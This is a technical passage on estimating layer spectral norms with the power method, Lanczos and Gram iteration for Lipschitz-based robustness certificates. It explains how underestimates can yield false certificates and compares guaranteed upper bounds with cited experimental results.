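If σ₂ is almost as large as σ₁, the ratio σ₂/σ₁ is close to 1 and v turns very slowly. Hajłasz, Musco and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices*, give a count of iterations that is always enough. Applied to WᵀW, it guarantees that s_k² falls short of σ₁² by at most a fraction δ after

ln(2/(δc₁²)) / (2(1 − (σ₂/σ₁)²))

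iterations, and that v by then points almost exactly along q₁. Take the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs. The average value of c₁² over random starts is 1/3072. With that value and δ = 1%, the formula gives 36 iterations for σ₂/σ₁ = 0.9, 335 for 0.99 and 3,334 for 0.999.

These counts are high because they require v to reach the right direction, but a certificate uses only the value of the norm. If we change the toy layer to diag(3, 2.99) and keep the same start, v is still 27° away from the top direction after 100 iterations. But the first estimate of the norm is already 2.995, within 0.2% of the true value, because this matrix stretches every vector by a factor of at least 2.99.

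O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft (1979), in *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix*, found the arrangement of eigenvalues that makes the estimate as bad as possible after a given number of iterations. In this worst case, all the other eigenvalues are equal and a little below the top one, because lower ones would fade sooner and higher ones would pull the average down less. Even then, s_k² reaches at least 90% of σ₁², which puts s_k within about 5% of the norm, after 5 iterations if c₁² is 1/10, 13 if it is 1/100 and 21 if it is 1/1000. These counts are enough whatever the other singular values are, and each tenfold drop in c₁² adds only about eight iterations.

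No such guarantee exists for the direction. Del Corso (1997), in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start*, proves that for any number of iterations there are matrices for which v stays nearly perpendicular to the top direction, on average over random starts. The other eigenvalues of these matrices are all equal and just below the top one, so almost any vector gives nearly the right value.

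### When the start misses the top direction

The other way to fail is to start with c₁ = 0. Starting from (0, 1) on diag(3, 2), the method returns 2 at every iteration and never 3, because a component that is zero stays zero under repeated multiplication.

A start that is only close to perpendicular still converges to the true norm, but the estimate can appear to have converged long before it has. From (0.001, 1), scaled to length 1, the estimate is 2.000 after each of the first three iterations, 2.347 after eight and 2.997 after twelve. Stopping as soon as the third decimal stopped changing would have given two thirds of the true norm.

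The usual precaution is to start from a random vector. If each entry is drawn from a standard normal distribution, every direction is equally likely and the probability that c₁ = 0 is zero, but c₁ can still be small. O'Leary and colleagues calculated that, for a matrix with n columns, c₁² is at least roughly 1/(64n) in at least nine out of ten random starts. At that value, reaching their 90% target takes about 19 more iterations than when c₁² is 1/n, or about 40 in total for n = 1000.

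In 1992 Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved a bound on the average error that makes no assumption about the singular values. In the simplified form that *Randomized matrix computations* derives, the average over random starts of the relative error (σ₁² − s_k²)/σ₁² is at most

(1 + ln √(2n) + ln k) / k.

The proof uses the same fact as the diag(3, 2.99) example. It splits the components at a threshold a fraction δ below σ₁². Components whose squared singular values lie above the threshold lower the average by at most a fraction δ, whatever their weight. Components below the threshold fade, and averaging over the possible values of c₁ shows that they add at most √(2n)·e^(−δk) to the relative error. With δ = ln(k√(2n))/k, the two parts add up to the bound.

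For n = 3072, the bound on the average error is about 10% after 100 iterations and 1.2% after 1,000. The relative error of the estimate itself is smaller than that of its square, by about half when the error is small. If there is a clear gap between the top two singular values, the same work gives a much better bound, √(2n)·(σ₂/σ₁)^(2k). With σ₂/σ₁ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2% after 50 iterations, compared with 19% for the gap-free bound. With σ₂/σ₁ = 0.999, it is still too large to be useful after 2,000 iterations. Both bounds are always valid, so one can use whichever is smaller. The exponent in the gap-dependent bound is 2k instead of the 4k in the long-run rate because the average includes the rare starting vectors with a very small c₁.

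Both bounds also allow for a slow start. According to *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), the estimate may not be meaningful until after about log n iterations, and the method is faster when several singular values tie for the largest. A tie helps because a random starting vector then has more of its length in directions that give the right answer.

On random matrices, the measured error shrinks more like the gap-free bound than the exponential one. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, ran the power method on 100 matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 random entries. It generally needed more than 2,000 iterations to match the exact norm to machine precision, with runs ranging from 90 to 5,000. Going from 10 iterations to 100 reduced the relative error only about tenfold, roughly as if the error were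 proportional to 1/k. Large random matrices like these have many singular values just below the largest one, which slows convergence. The weights of a trained layer are not random in this way, so the counts do not carry over directly, but they show that a fixed number of iterations, such as ten or twenty, can leave a visible error.

The Lanczos method gets a more accurate estimate from the same multiplications because it finds the best estimate among all combinations of the vectors so far, while the power method uses only the latest one. Urschel (2020), in *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method*, quotes Kuczyński and Woźniakowski's gap-free bound for Lanczos, in which the error falls roughly as 1/k² instead of 1/k. For n = 3072 and 100 iterations, that bound is about 0.7%, against 10% for the power method. Later work that Urschel cites proved that, in the worst case, Lanczos needs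 at least on the order of log n iterations before its estimate is useful, although Kuczyński and Woźniakowski had suspected from their experiments that matrix size might not matter. The same limit applies to the power method, which can never beat Lanczos from the same start. Lanczos estimates also approach the norm from below, so an unfinished estimate is still not safe to use as an upper bound.

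### Convolutional layers

The power method uses W only to compute Wv and Wᵀu, so a convolutional layer's huge matrix never has to be written out. Running the layer on v as if it were an image, without the biases, gives Wv. Applying the transposed convolution to u gives Wᵀu. This operation sends each output value back to the input positions it came from, multiplied by the same kernel weights. Deep learning software already has it because training uses it to carry gradients backwards through the layer.

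For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net, the full matrix would have about 100 million entries. Multiplying a vector by it entry by entry would take that many multiplications, while running the convolution takes fewer than 900,000.

A small example shows that applying a convolution and its transposed convolution in turn gives the layer's norm. The kernel (1, 1) without padding turns four numbers (a, b, c, d) into the sums (a + b, b + c, c + d). Its transposed convolution turns (p, q, r) into (p, p + q, q + r, r). Starting from four equal entries, power iteration gives the estimates 1.732, 1.844 and 1.848, the last of which matches the true norm to three decimals.

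With a stride of 2, the layer skips every other position and computes only a + b and c + d, so its norm drops to √2, about 1.414. With a stride of 1 and circular padding, which joins the two ends of the signal, it also computes d + a, and its norm rises to 2. The same kernel therefore gives three different norms, depending on the stride and padding. The power method converges to the right one in each case because it runs the layer with its actual settings.

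Using the kernel's own norm, √2, would leave out the effect of these settings. Miyato and colleagues (2018) used a shortcut of this kind, rearranging the kernel into a small matrix and computing that matrix's norm. Delattre and colleagues call the result a loose proxy for the convolution's norm.

### The Fourier alternative

With circular padding and a stride of 1, the Fourier transform gives the layer's norm exactly, without power iteration on the whole layer. It splits the layer into independent parts, one for each frequency. If the layer has one input channel and one output channel, each part is a number, and the layer's norm is the largest of their absolute values. For the kernel (1, 1) on a ring of four positions, these absolute values are 2, √2, 0 and √2, so the norm is 2.

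With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2019) computed a full singular value decomposition of each matrix. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, build networks whose trainable weights are the Fourier coefficients, so the norms take little computation. They offer the resulting bounds as diagnostics, not as robustness guarantees.

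But most convolutional layers in common networks pad with a constant, usually zero, so the Fourier method gives the exact norm of a slightly different layer, one with circular padding. This value may be too large, like the 2 above for a layer whose norm without padding is 1.848. It may also be too small, in which case it is not a valid bound for the zero-padded layer. Take the kernel (1, −1) on three numbers. With circular padding the layer computes a − b, b − c and c − a, and its norm is √3, about 1.732. With a zero after the last number it computes a − b, b − c and c, and its norm is about 1.802. The circular norm is smaller because this kernel responds most strongly to signals that alternate in sign, and signs cannot alternate all the way around a ring of three positions.

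On real networks, the circular values have tended to be larger. Delattre and colleagues compared them with the results of 100 power iterations on each layer as built, for several networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the ratio between the two bounds on the whole network and the time each calculation took.

| Network | Circular bound ÷ power method bound | Time, Fourier with full decompositions | Time, power method |
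|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 525 s | 0.64 s |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 | 185 s | 0.71 s |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 | 725 s | 3.01 s |

Padding probably does not explain the whole difference. For ResNet152, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.46 over 100 runs. The Fourier calculation gives the same answer every time, so all of that variation came from the power method's random starts, which suggests that 100 iterations were too few for it to converge in some layers. The true ratio may well be lower than 1.92.

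The power method's running time also grows with the size of the image and the kernel, because each iteration runs the convolution. In tests on simulated layers, Delattre and colleagues found that the power method slowed down quickly as either grew, while the faster methods that assume circular padding took almost the same time at every size tested.

### How the method came into neural networks

Power iteration was first used in deep learning to control training, some years before GloRo Nets used it. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalized the spectral norms of a network's layers to help the network generalize to new data. Miyato and colleagues then introduced spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its estimated spectral norm. They used it to stabilize generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real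 ones.

Neither purpose requires an exact norm, so a rough estimate that took little computation was good enough. Farnia and colleagues (2019) wanted adversarial training to generalize better, and Ryu and colleagues (2019) worked on image denoising. Both groups replaced the rearranged kernel with the convolution and its transpose. According to Delattre and colleagues, both ran only one iteration at a time to save computation. Gouk and colleagues (2021) used spectral norms to limit the Lipschitz constants of layers during training, and added rules for skip connections and batch normalization.

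Leino and colleagues adopted the procedure from Farnia and Gouk for use in GloRo Nets. During training, they keep each layer's v between weight updates, so each update needs only a few more iterations.

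## Why certification needs a converged estimate and training does not

In exact arithmetic, a power-method estimate never exceeds the spectral norm. Stopping early therefore makes the Lipschitz bound K and the required margin εK too small, so the check can pass inputs that it should reject. Training tolerates this error because no guarantee to users depends on the estimates it uses along the way.

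All of the shortfall comes from the earlier layers, because the last layer's factor in K_ij is the length of w_j − w_i, which needs no iteration.

### A false certificate

In the toy network, the input (1, 0) has a margin of 0.29 and the true K is 3. Only the norm of diag(3, 2) needs estimating. The table shows each iteration of the power method from the starting vector (1, 1)/√2, with the result of the check at ε = 0.1.

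| Iterations | Estimated K | Required margin | Result at ε = 0.1 | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 0.255 | certified, wrongly | 0.1137 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 0.286 | certified, wrongly | 0.1014 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 0.297 | refused | 0.0977 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 0.299 | refused | 0.0969 |
| exact norm | 3 | 0.300 | refused | 0.0967 |

The first two certificates are false because the input (0.9, 0) is exactly 0.1 away and belongs to class 2.

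Two iterations give the correct answer at ε = 0.1, but not at every radius. At ε = 0.097, the estimate 2.969 requires a margin of only 0.288, so the check passes. But the input (0.903, 0), which is 0.097 away, has scores of 2.709 and 2.71, so the prediction changes here too. More iterations narrow the range of radii with false certificates, but from this starting vector no finite number of iterations eliminates it.

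An estimate that is too low does not always produce a false certificate. In the toy network, the layer product equals the true Lipschitz constant, but in real networks it is usually larger. For the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net, the layer product was 15.8 and the steepest change that Leino and colleagues could find was 11.0. An estimate of 15.0 would be about 5% below the layer product but might still be above the true constant. Nobody knows where between 11.0 and 15.8 that constant lies, so the check would no longer be proven correct.

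### Small errors multiply

The layer estimates are all too low, so their errors never cancel. If each of eight layers has an estimate 1% below its norm, multiplying them gives a Lipschitz bound K that is 7.7% too low (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923). The certified radius is inversely proportional to K, so it is 8.4% too large. An input with a correct certified radius of 0.131 would then pass a check at 36/255, or about 0.141.

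Tobler and colleagues tested their certifier on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and a Fashion MNIST network with twelve. To keep the product of eight estimates within 1% of the correct value, each estimate has to be within about an eighth of a percent.

### What training needs from the estimate

During training, K enters the loss through the ⊥ score. Suppose the toy network is being trained at ε = 0.1 and the current estimate of K is 2.859. The ⊥ score at (1, 0) is then 2.71 + 0.286 = 2.996, just below the top score of 3, so the example counts as certified. With the converged K, the ⊥ score is 3.01 and the network abstains. The low estimate made the loss slightly too lenient on this example, and the finished network cannot certify it. This lowers VRA, but the finished network issues no false certificate if its final K is right.

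Leino and colleagues make the same argument. They concede that their shortcut may not give an upper bound during training, but call this "inconsequential" if a true upper bound computed afterwards can still certify the model. They expect it can, provided the weights do not change too quickly.

Following earlier work, they often trained at a larger ε than they tested at because this gave better results. It also left room for error in the Lipschitz estimate. They trained their MinMax network for MNIST at ε = 1.74 and tested it at 1.58, so training with an estimate up to 9% too low would still have targeted at least the margin that the test required. They trained and tested their MinMax network for CIFAR-10 at 0.141, which left no such room.

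Training also requires a way to change the weights to reduce K. Luo and colleagues point out that power iteration is differentiable, so gradients can pass through the estimate to the weights. With v held fixed, a gradient step makes W stretch v less. If v has not quite reached the direction W stretches most, the step slightly reduces stretching along the wrong direction, and later steps can correct this.

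A guaranteed but loose upper bound can even be a worse choice for training than a power-method estimate. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduces a layer whose formula contains the spectral norm of its own weights. Overestimating this norm would make the layer shrink differences between inputs more than necessary and limit what it can learn. The paper therefore uses the power method in training, but requires it to converge before certified accuracy is computed.

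### The warm start

One or a few iterations from a random vector would give a poor estimate, as the first rows of the table show. The warm start avoids this by beginning from the vector saved at the previous training step. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the saved vector is already close to the new top direction. Miyato and colleagues described this method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) and found one iteration per step sufficient.

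For example, suppose an update adds 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(3, 2). The norm rises from 3 to 3.0025, and the top direction turns by about 3°. The saved vector (1, 0) gives an estimate of 3.0004 before any iteration and 3.0021 after one, which is 0.01% too low. Starting from (1, 1)/√2 instead gives 2.599 and takes four iterations to exceed 3.0004.

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia et al., 2018) reuses the saved vector in the same way. Miyato and colleagues scale every layer to a fixed norm, whereas Farnia and colleagues shrink a layer only if its estimated norm exceeds a chosen limit. When either method rescales a layer, an estimate that is 1% too low leaves the layer's norm about 1% above the target. A certificate computed with the target in place of the true norm would include that error.

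The technique is still in use. *PC Layer* (2026), a method for pre-training language models, saves a vector for each side of the matrix and calls the procedure "streaming power iteration".

A saved vector can lag behind when the largest singular value moves to a different direction. Suppose training turns diag(3, 2) into diag(2.9, 3), and the saved vector has a component of only 0.001 along the second axis. That component grows relative to the first by 7% per iteration, so it needs about 100 iterations to match it. At five iterations per update, the estimate stays near 2.9 for most of 20 updates, about 3% too low. That error hardly matters in training, but it would matter if training stopped then and someone used the estimate to certify.

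The saved vector can also get stuck permanently. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that in batch normalization layers it converged to a vector with a single nonzero entry, then stayed there however much the other parameters changed. Batch normalization scales each channel separately, so its matrix is diagonal. An entry that has reached zero stays zero, because training changes the scales but not the singular directions. If the saved vector is exactly (1, 0) and training changes the layer from diag(3, 2) to diag(1, 2), the power method returns 1, half the true norm, however many iterations it runs. Tsuzuku and colleagues prevented this by adding a small perturbation to the vector at every iteration. For a diagonal matrix, one can also compute the norm directly as the largest absolute entry. Dense and convolutional layers are less likely to have this problem because weight updates usually rotate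 their top singular directions, which gives the saved vector a component along the new top direction that the iteration can amplify.

### Iteration counts in GloRo training

Leino and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 iterations per update and, when results were tied, chose the smaller number to save time. All four of their MinMax networks used 5. The ReLU networks used 10 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and either 5 or 1 on Tiny-ImageNet.

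The Tiny-ImageNet network trained with one iteration reached a VRA of 15.6%, against 13.2% for the one trained with five. One iteration per update can therefore train a network that later certifies some of its predictions. The comparison does not show that fewer iterations are better, because the two networks were also trained with different losses and numbers of epochs. Leino and colleagues suspect that more iterations in training might lead to tighter bounds.

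With a warm start, the five iterations per update accumulate across updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the MinMax network trained on batches of 512, so each epoch (one pass through the training images) made about 98 updates and nearly 500 iterations. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the second half of training. By the end, the matrices were barely changing, and the saved vectors had ample time to converge.

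Leino and colleagues also ran the power method to convergence after each epoch, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, and computed every reported verified robust accuracy (VRA) from converged values. Their software stored the vectors in the same file as the weights so later users could start from them when certifying.

Starting the power method from the saved vector is risky if the file comes from someone else. Whoever supplies the weights could also supply a vector perpendicular to the top singular direction, which would make the method return too small a norm. Starting from a fresh random vector prevents this and also guards against a saved vector that got stuck during training.

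### What a stopping rule can promise

A tolerance rule typically stops power iteration when two successive estimates differ by less than a set amount. This difference measures how much the estimate changed in the last step, which may be a poor guide to its distance from the converged value.

In the final phase of convergence, each iteration multiplies the error by roughly ρ = (σ₂/σ₁)⁴, so the remaining error is about ρ/(1 − ρ) times the last change in the estimate. That is about a quarter of the last change for diag(3, 2), and about 24 times the last change when σ₂/σ₁ = 0.99. In the second case, with a norm of 1 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the estimate would stop about 0.00024 too low, and eight such layers would make the product of the norms 0.2% too low. This error is small, but much larger than one would expect from the tolerance.

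Before the final phase, the relation can fail completely. In the earlier run on diag(3, 2) from (0.001, 1), for example, the estimate stays near 2 at first. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would stop that run after one iteration. The certified radius at (1, 0) would then be 0.145, although the network's prediction changes at a distance of 0.0967.

That starting vector is unlikely in two dimensions, but in large layers an ordinary random start can have the same effect. For example, suppose a layer has 3,072 inputs, one singular value of 1 and all the others 0.95. An average random start has 1/3072 of its squared length along the top direction, so the first estimate is 0.95, and one iteration raises it by about 0.000004. The rule then stops the run with an estimate 5% below the true norm, although 60 iterations would have reached 0.999. If eight layers had this form, the product of their estimates would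 be a third too low. Real layers have more varied singular values, and requiring a minimum number of iterations would avoid this failure.

Parlett, Simon and Stringer (1982) discuss this well-known problem under the name "misconvergence" in *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm*. Checking the residual (the length of WᵀWv − s²v, where s is the current estimate) does not reliably detect it. A small residual proves that s² is close to some eigenvalue of WᵀW, but that eigenvalue may not be the largest. In the run from (0.001, 1), the residual starts at only 0.005 because s² is very close to the eigenvalue 4, while the largest eigenvalue is 9. *Computing probabilistic bounds for extreme eigenvalues of symmetric matrices* gives the same warning for the Lanczos method.

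It also offers a way out, which is to use the randomness of the start to compute upper bounds that hold with a chosen probability. The power method allows a simple version. After k iterations without scaling, the vector's length is at least |c₁|σ₁^(2k), where c₁ is the starting vector's component along the top direction. So σ₁ is at most

(length / |c₁|)^(1/(2k)).

The length is the product of all the numbers the method divided by. The value of c₁ is unknown, but for a random start we can calculate the probability that |c₁| is very small. With 3,072 inputs, the chance that it is below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ is one in a million. Using that value gives an upper bound at most 9% above the true norm after 100 iterations and at most 0.9% above it after 1,000, without any assumption about the singular values.

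The calculation requires a starting vector drawn independently of the weights. It does not apply to a vector saved from training, which depends on them. A warm start therefore saves iterations but rules out the only probability statement available for the power method.

GloRo certificates are deterministic only if K is a true upper bound. If K is computed from a random start, any guarantee that it is an upper bound is probabilistic. This weakens the contrast that Leino and colleagues draw between their deterministic guarantee and randomized smoothing, which certifies an input by classifying up to 100,000 noisy copies of it and typically accepts an error rate of about 0.1%. The chance that K is too low can be far smaller than that, but because every certificate uses the same layer norms, one bad estimate could produce false certificates for many inputs at once.

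### The strict view and the practical one

Tobler and colleagues reject the power method for certification. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code, and required a proof that every computed layer norm is at least the true one. The power method cannot meet that requirement because it approaches the true norm from below, and an unlucky starting vector can keep it from converging to that norm. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) also says that reliable certificates need a true upper bound.

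Other papers accept a good approximation. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) acknowledges that the power method gives an underestimate, and therefore no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but adds that people usually choose enough iterations for an accurate result. It cites earlier work in which five were enough. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* considers 100 iterations sufficient and notes that they are needed only once per layer, after training.

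The accuracy of the estimate after 100 iterations depends on the layer. For the worst arrangement of singular values that O'Leary and colleagues identified, with 3,072 inputs and an average starting vector, the estimate can still be about 1.3% too low. Eight such layers would make the product about 10% too low. A trained network is unlikely to have eight such layers, and the estimates for most layers will be much more accurate.

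The available measurements favor the practical view. In the three networks that Tobler and colleagues tested, replacing converged estimates with guaranteed bounds changed the certified share of test images by at most 0.3 percentage points. But these results cannot rule out a stalled estimate on another network. A converged estimate is probably accurate enough for measuring VRA in a research paper. It is harder to defend for a certificate that someone relies on for safety, because such a certificate is meant to exclude the rare cases that tests miss.

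There is little disagreement that training does not need a converged estimate. Tobler and colleagues trained their own networks with the GloRo method and consider the original implementation sufficient for training. For deployment in safety-critical systems, they recommend a verified certifier. The weights no longer change after training, so the certifier can use a slower method that approaches the norm from above.

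## Upper bounds that hold before convergence

No stopping rule can guarantee that the power method has converged. One can avoid this problem by using a method that approaches the norm from above, by adding a margin to the estimate in case the starting vector was unlucky, or by building layers whose norm is known in advance.

### Upper bounds from a single formula

Some upper bounds on the spectral norm need no iteration. One is the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It also equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where the σ's are the singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm σ₁. For diag(3, 2), the first layer of the toy network, the Frobenius norm is √13, or about 3.606, while the spectral norm is 3.

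Another upper bound on the spectral norm is the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, where both sums use the absolute values of the entries. For diag(3, 2), it gives 3, which is the exact norm. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose norm is about 1.618, it gives 2, which is looser than the Frobenius norm of about 1.732.

These formulas are valid but far too loose for a deep network. The Frobenius norm includes every singular value, so for a layer that stretches 128 directions equally, it is √128, or about 11.3, times too large. On trained networks, Murray found that the two formulas overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, these factors multiply to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, so no prediction would have a large enough margin to pass the check.

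Convolutional layers have the same problem. Araujo and colleagues (2021) derived a formula that gives a valid bound for layers with zero padding. Delattre and colleagues found that its values for individual layers of the image network ResNet18 were 1.4 to 7.7 times the power method's. The ratio was about 3 × 10¹⁰ for the whole network and about 3 × 10⁹⁶ for the much deeper ResNet152.

### Gram iteration

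Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm and tightens it. Set A₀ = M and repeatedly replace the matrix by its transpose times itself:

A_(k+1) = A_kᵀA_k.

After n iterations, the bound is

‖M‖ ≤ ‖A_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

The proof uses the fact that the singular values of AᵀA are the squares of those of A. Each iteration therefore squares the spectral norm, so ‖A_n‖ = ‖M‖^(2ⁿ). The Frobenius norm of A_n is at least its spectral norm, and taking the 2ⁿ-th root of both gives the bound. This holds for every n, including zero, so stopping at any iteration still gives a valid bound.

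The table compares Gram iteration on diag(3, 2) with the earlier power-method run from (1, 1)/√2.

| Iterations | A_n | Gram bound | Power-method estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diag(3, 2) | 3.606 | 2.550 |
| 1 | diag(9, 4) | 3.138 | 2.859 |
| 2 | diag(81, 16) | 3.014 | 2.969 |
| 3 | diag(6561, 256) | 3.0003 | 2.994 |

At the input (1, 0), where the margin is 0.29, the radius certified with Gram iteration grows from 0.0804 with no iterations to 0.0924 after one and 0.0962 after two. The true distance to the boundary is 0.0967. Stopping early leaves some predictions uncertified that more iterations would certify, but it never produces a false certificate.

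The possible excess is also known in advance. Written in terms of the singular values, the bound is

σ₁ · (Σ (σ_i/σ₁)^(2ⁿ⁺¹))^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹).

Each term of the sum is at most 1, so the sum is at most m for a matrix with m singular values. After n iterations, the bound is therefore at most m^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) times the true norm. For m = 128, this factor is 11.3 with no iterations, 1.08 after five and 1.0012 after eleven. These figures hold for any singular values, and the method uses no random start.

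Convergence is usually much faster than this worst case. Once the smaller singular values contribute little, each iteration roughly squares the relative error, which about doubles the number of correct digits. Delattre and colleagues prove that the order of convergence is arbitrarily close to 2 when σ₁ is larger than σ₂. If they are equal, each iteration only halves the error in the long run.

Gram iteration is fast because it squares repeatedly. The power method applies MᵀM once per iteration, while n Gram iterations compute MᵀM to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, so ten iterations reach the 512th power. Each column of that matrix is the result of 512 power iterations, without scaling, from one coordinate direction. The Frobenius norm combines the lengths of all the columns, so Gram iteration in effect starts from every coordinate direction at once, and the top direction cannot be perpendicular to all of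 them.

Squaring also makes the numbers grow quickly. For diag(3, 2), the largest entry after seven iterations is 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. To avoid this, the algorithm divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm before the next product and undoes the divisions at the end. For example, dividing diag(3, 2) by 3.606 gives diag(0.832, 0.555). One iteration on that matrix gives a bound of 0.870, and multiplying by 3.606 recovers 3.138. The certifier must also account for rounding errors in these steps. Tobler and colleagues do this by adding a bound on the error to the result.

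### Measured against the power method

Delattre and colleagues also ran Gram iteration on the random matrices from their power-method test, using a full singular value decomposition as the reference. A negative error means the estimate is too low.

| Method | Iterations | Relative error | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power method | 10 | −3.3 × 10⁻² | 1.1 ms |
| Power method | 100 | −1.4 × 10⁻³ | 10 ms |
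| Power method | 1,000 | −2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration | 12 | +4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 ms |
| Full decomposition | – | reference | 1,470 ms |

The errors fit the theory, but the reported times for Gram iteration may be too short. For square matrices with 50,000 rows, the same paper reports ten iterations in 4 milliseconds. Those iterations require about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and finishing them in that time would take a processor thousands of times faster than the graphics card in the experiment. The timer probably stopped before the card had finished. The times for smaller matrices may be wrong for the same reason, so the table is better evidence of the method's accuracy than of its speed.

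### Gram iteration on convolutions

Gram iteration requires the matrix itself, which for a convolutional layer is usually too large to write out. Delattre and colleagues therefore assume circular padding and work with the small Fourier matrices, one per frequency. They run Gram iteration on these matrices in parallel and take the largest result. On ResNet152, this gave the same bound for the whole network as full decompositions of the small matrices, in 0.26 seconds instead of 725.

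The result is a guaranteed bound only for circular padding. In Delattre and colleagues' table for ResNet18, Gram iteration gives 4.39 for one layer with 128 input and 128 output channels, while the power method, run on the zero-padded layer, gives 4.41. The power method never exceeds the true norm except through rounding, so the norm of the zero-padded layer is at least about 4.41, and 4.39 is not a valid bound for it. This contradicts the paper's statement that the Gram iteration values for ResNet18 are always above those of the power method.

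Adding rows and columns of zeros to the image fixes this. For a kernel of odd width k, (k − 1)/2 of each are enough to keep the kernel from wrapping around to the opposite side of the original image. A circular convolution on the enlarged image then reproduces every output of the zero-padded layer, along with some extra outputs. Adding zeros does not change the length of the input, and discarding the extra outputs cannot increase the length of the output, so the circular norm at the larger size is a valid bound for the zero-padded layer.

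In the earlier example, the kernel (1, −1) on three numbers had a circular norm of 1.732, below the true norm of 1.802. Adding one position raises the circular norm to 2, which is a valid bound. This kind of bound also holds for strided layers, because a layer with a stride of 2, for example, computes only some of the outputs of the same layer with a stride of 1.

An upper-bound formula can give an invalid result if power iteration supplies one of its inputs. Singla and colleagues (2021) bound a convolution's norm by the norms of four rearrangements of its kernel, which they estimate by power iteration. For one ResNet18 layer with a 1-by-1 kernel, their method gave 2.03, while power iteration on the layer itself gave 2.05. With a 1-by-1 kernel, all four rearrangements have the same norm as the layer, so the formula could not compensate for an underestimate.

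### How many certificates the guarantee costs

Replacing an estimate that may be too low with a guaranteed upper bound makes K larger, so some predictions lose their certificates. Tobler and colleagues measured this drop in certified predictions on three networks of dense ReLU layers. They computed the layer norms with a formally verified Gram iteration and compared the share of test images certified this way with the share certified by the original GloRo program, which used the power method.

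| Test set | ε | Gram iterations | Certified with Gram bounds | Certified with the power method | Loss of VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 11 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 12 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 12 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 0.22 points |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so the net differences are 2, 5 and 30 images.

The guarantee is only one of several causes of the differences. The Gram bounds are slightly too high after a finite number of iterations. Apart from the small allowance for rounding, the worst-case formula limits this excess to 0.95% of the layer product for the MNIST network and 0.5% for the CIFAR-10 network. The power-method estimates may be too low, partly because of a coding error in the GloRo program. That program also uses floating-point arithmetic, while the verified certifier uses exact fractions.

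A correct check may therefore have to reject some of the 30 CIFAR-10 images. The certified share falls from nearly 100% at a radius of zero to 46% at 0.141. If it fell evenly over that range, a difference of only about 0.6% in K would change the result for 30 images.

The looseness of the layer product matters much more than how the norms are computed. On MNIST, attacks left 97.46% of the predictions unchanged, so up to 1.72 percentage points of stable predictions had no certificate. The two ways of computing the norms differed by only 0.02 points. On CIFAR-10, Murray measured the corresponding share of stable predictions without a certificate at 20.5%. For these networks, there is little reason to accept an unproven norm to gain a few more certificates.

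### Correcting the power method for an unlucky start

With a fresh random start, k iterations of the power method also give the probabilistic upper bound from the previous section,

(length / |c₁|)^(1/(2k)),

where a small number δ, which |c₁| almost certainly exceeds, takes the place of the unknown |c₁|.

A random vector of length 1 in n dimensions has components of typical size 1/√n, distributed almost like a normal variable. For n of at least 3, the probability that |c₁| is below δ is at most

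δ √(2n/π).

The bound is at most δ^(−1/(2k)) times the norm. For 3,072 inputs and a failure chance of one in a million, it is therefore at most 9% above the norm after 100 iterations and 0.9% above it after 1,000, matching the earlier figures.

Dixon published a bound of this kind in 1983. Making failure much less likely loosens the bound only slightly, because the root shrinks the effect of δ. At 1,000 iterations, lowering the failure chance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the maximum excess from 0.9% to 1.6%. But the excess shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/k, and it compounds across layers. For eight layers with 3,072 inputs each, 1,000 iterations per layer could leave the product about 7% too large, with a total failure chance of at most eight in a million. Eleven Gram iterations per layer would leave it at most 1.6% too large, with no chance of failure apart from rounding or coding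 errors.

The starting vector must be independent of the weights, so the certifier cannot use a vector saved during training or a new one that the supplier of the weights could predict. If the certifier always used the same published random seed, for example, an attacker could choose weights whose top direction is perpendicular to the starting vector. To prevent this, the certifier should draw the vector after it receives the weights.

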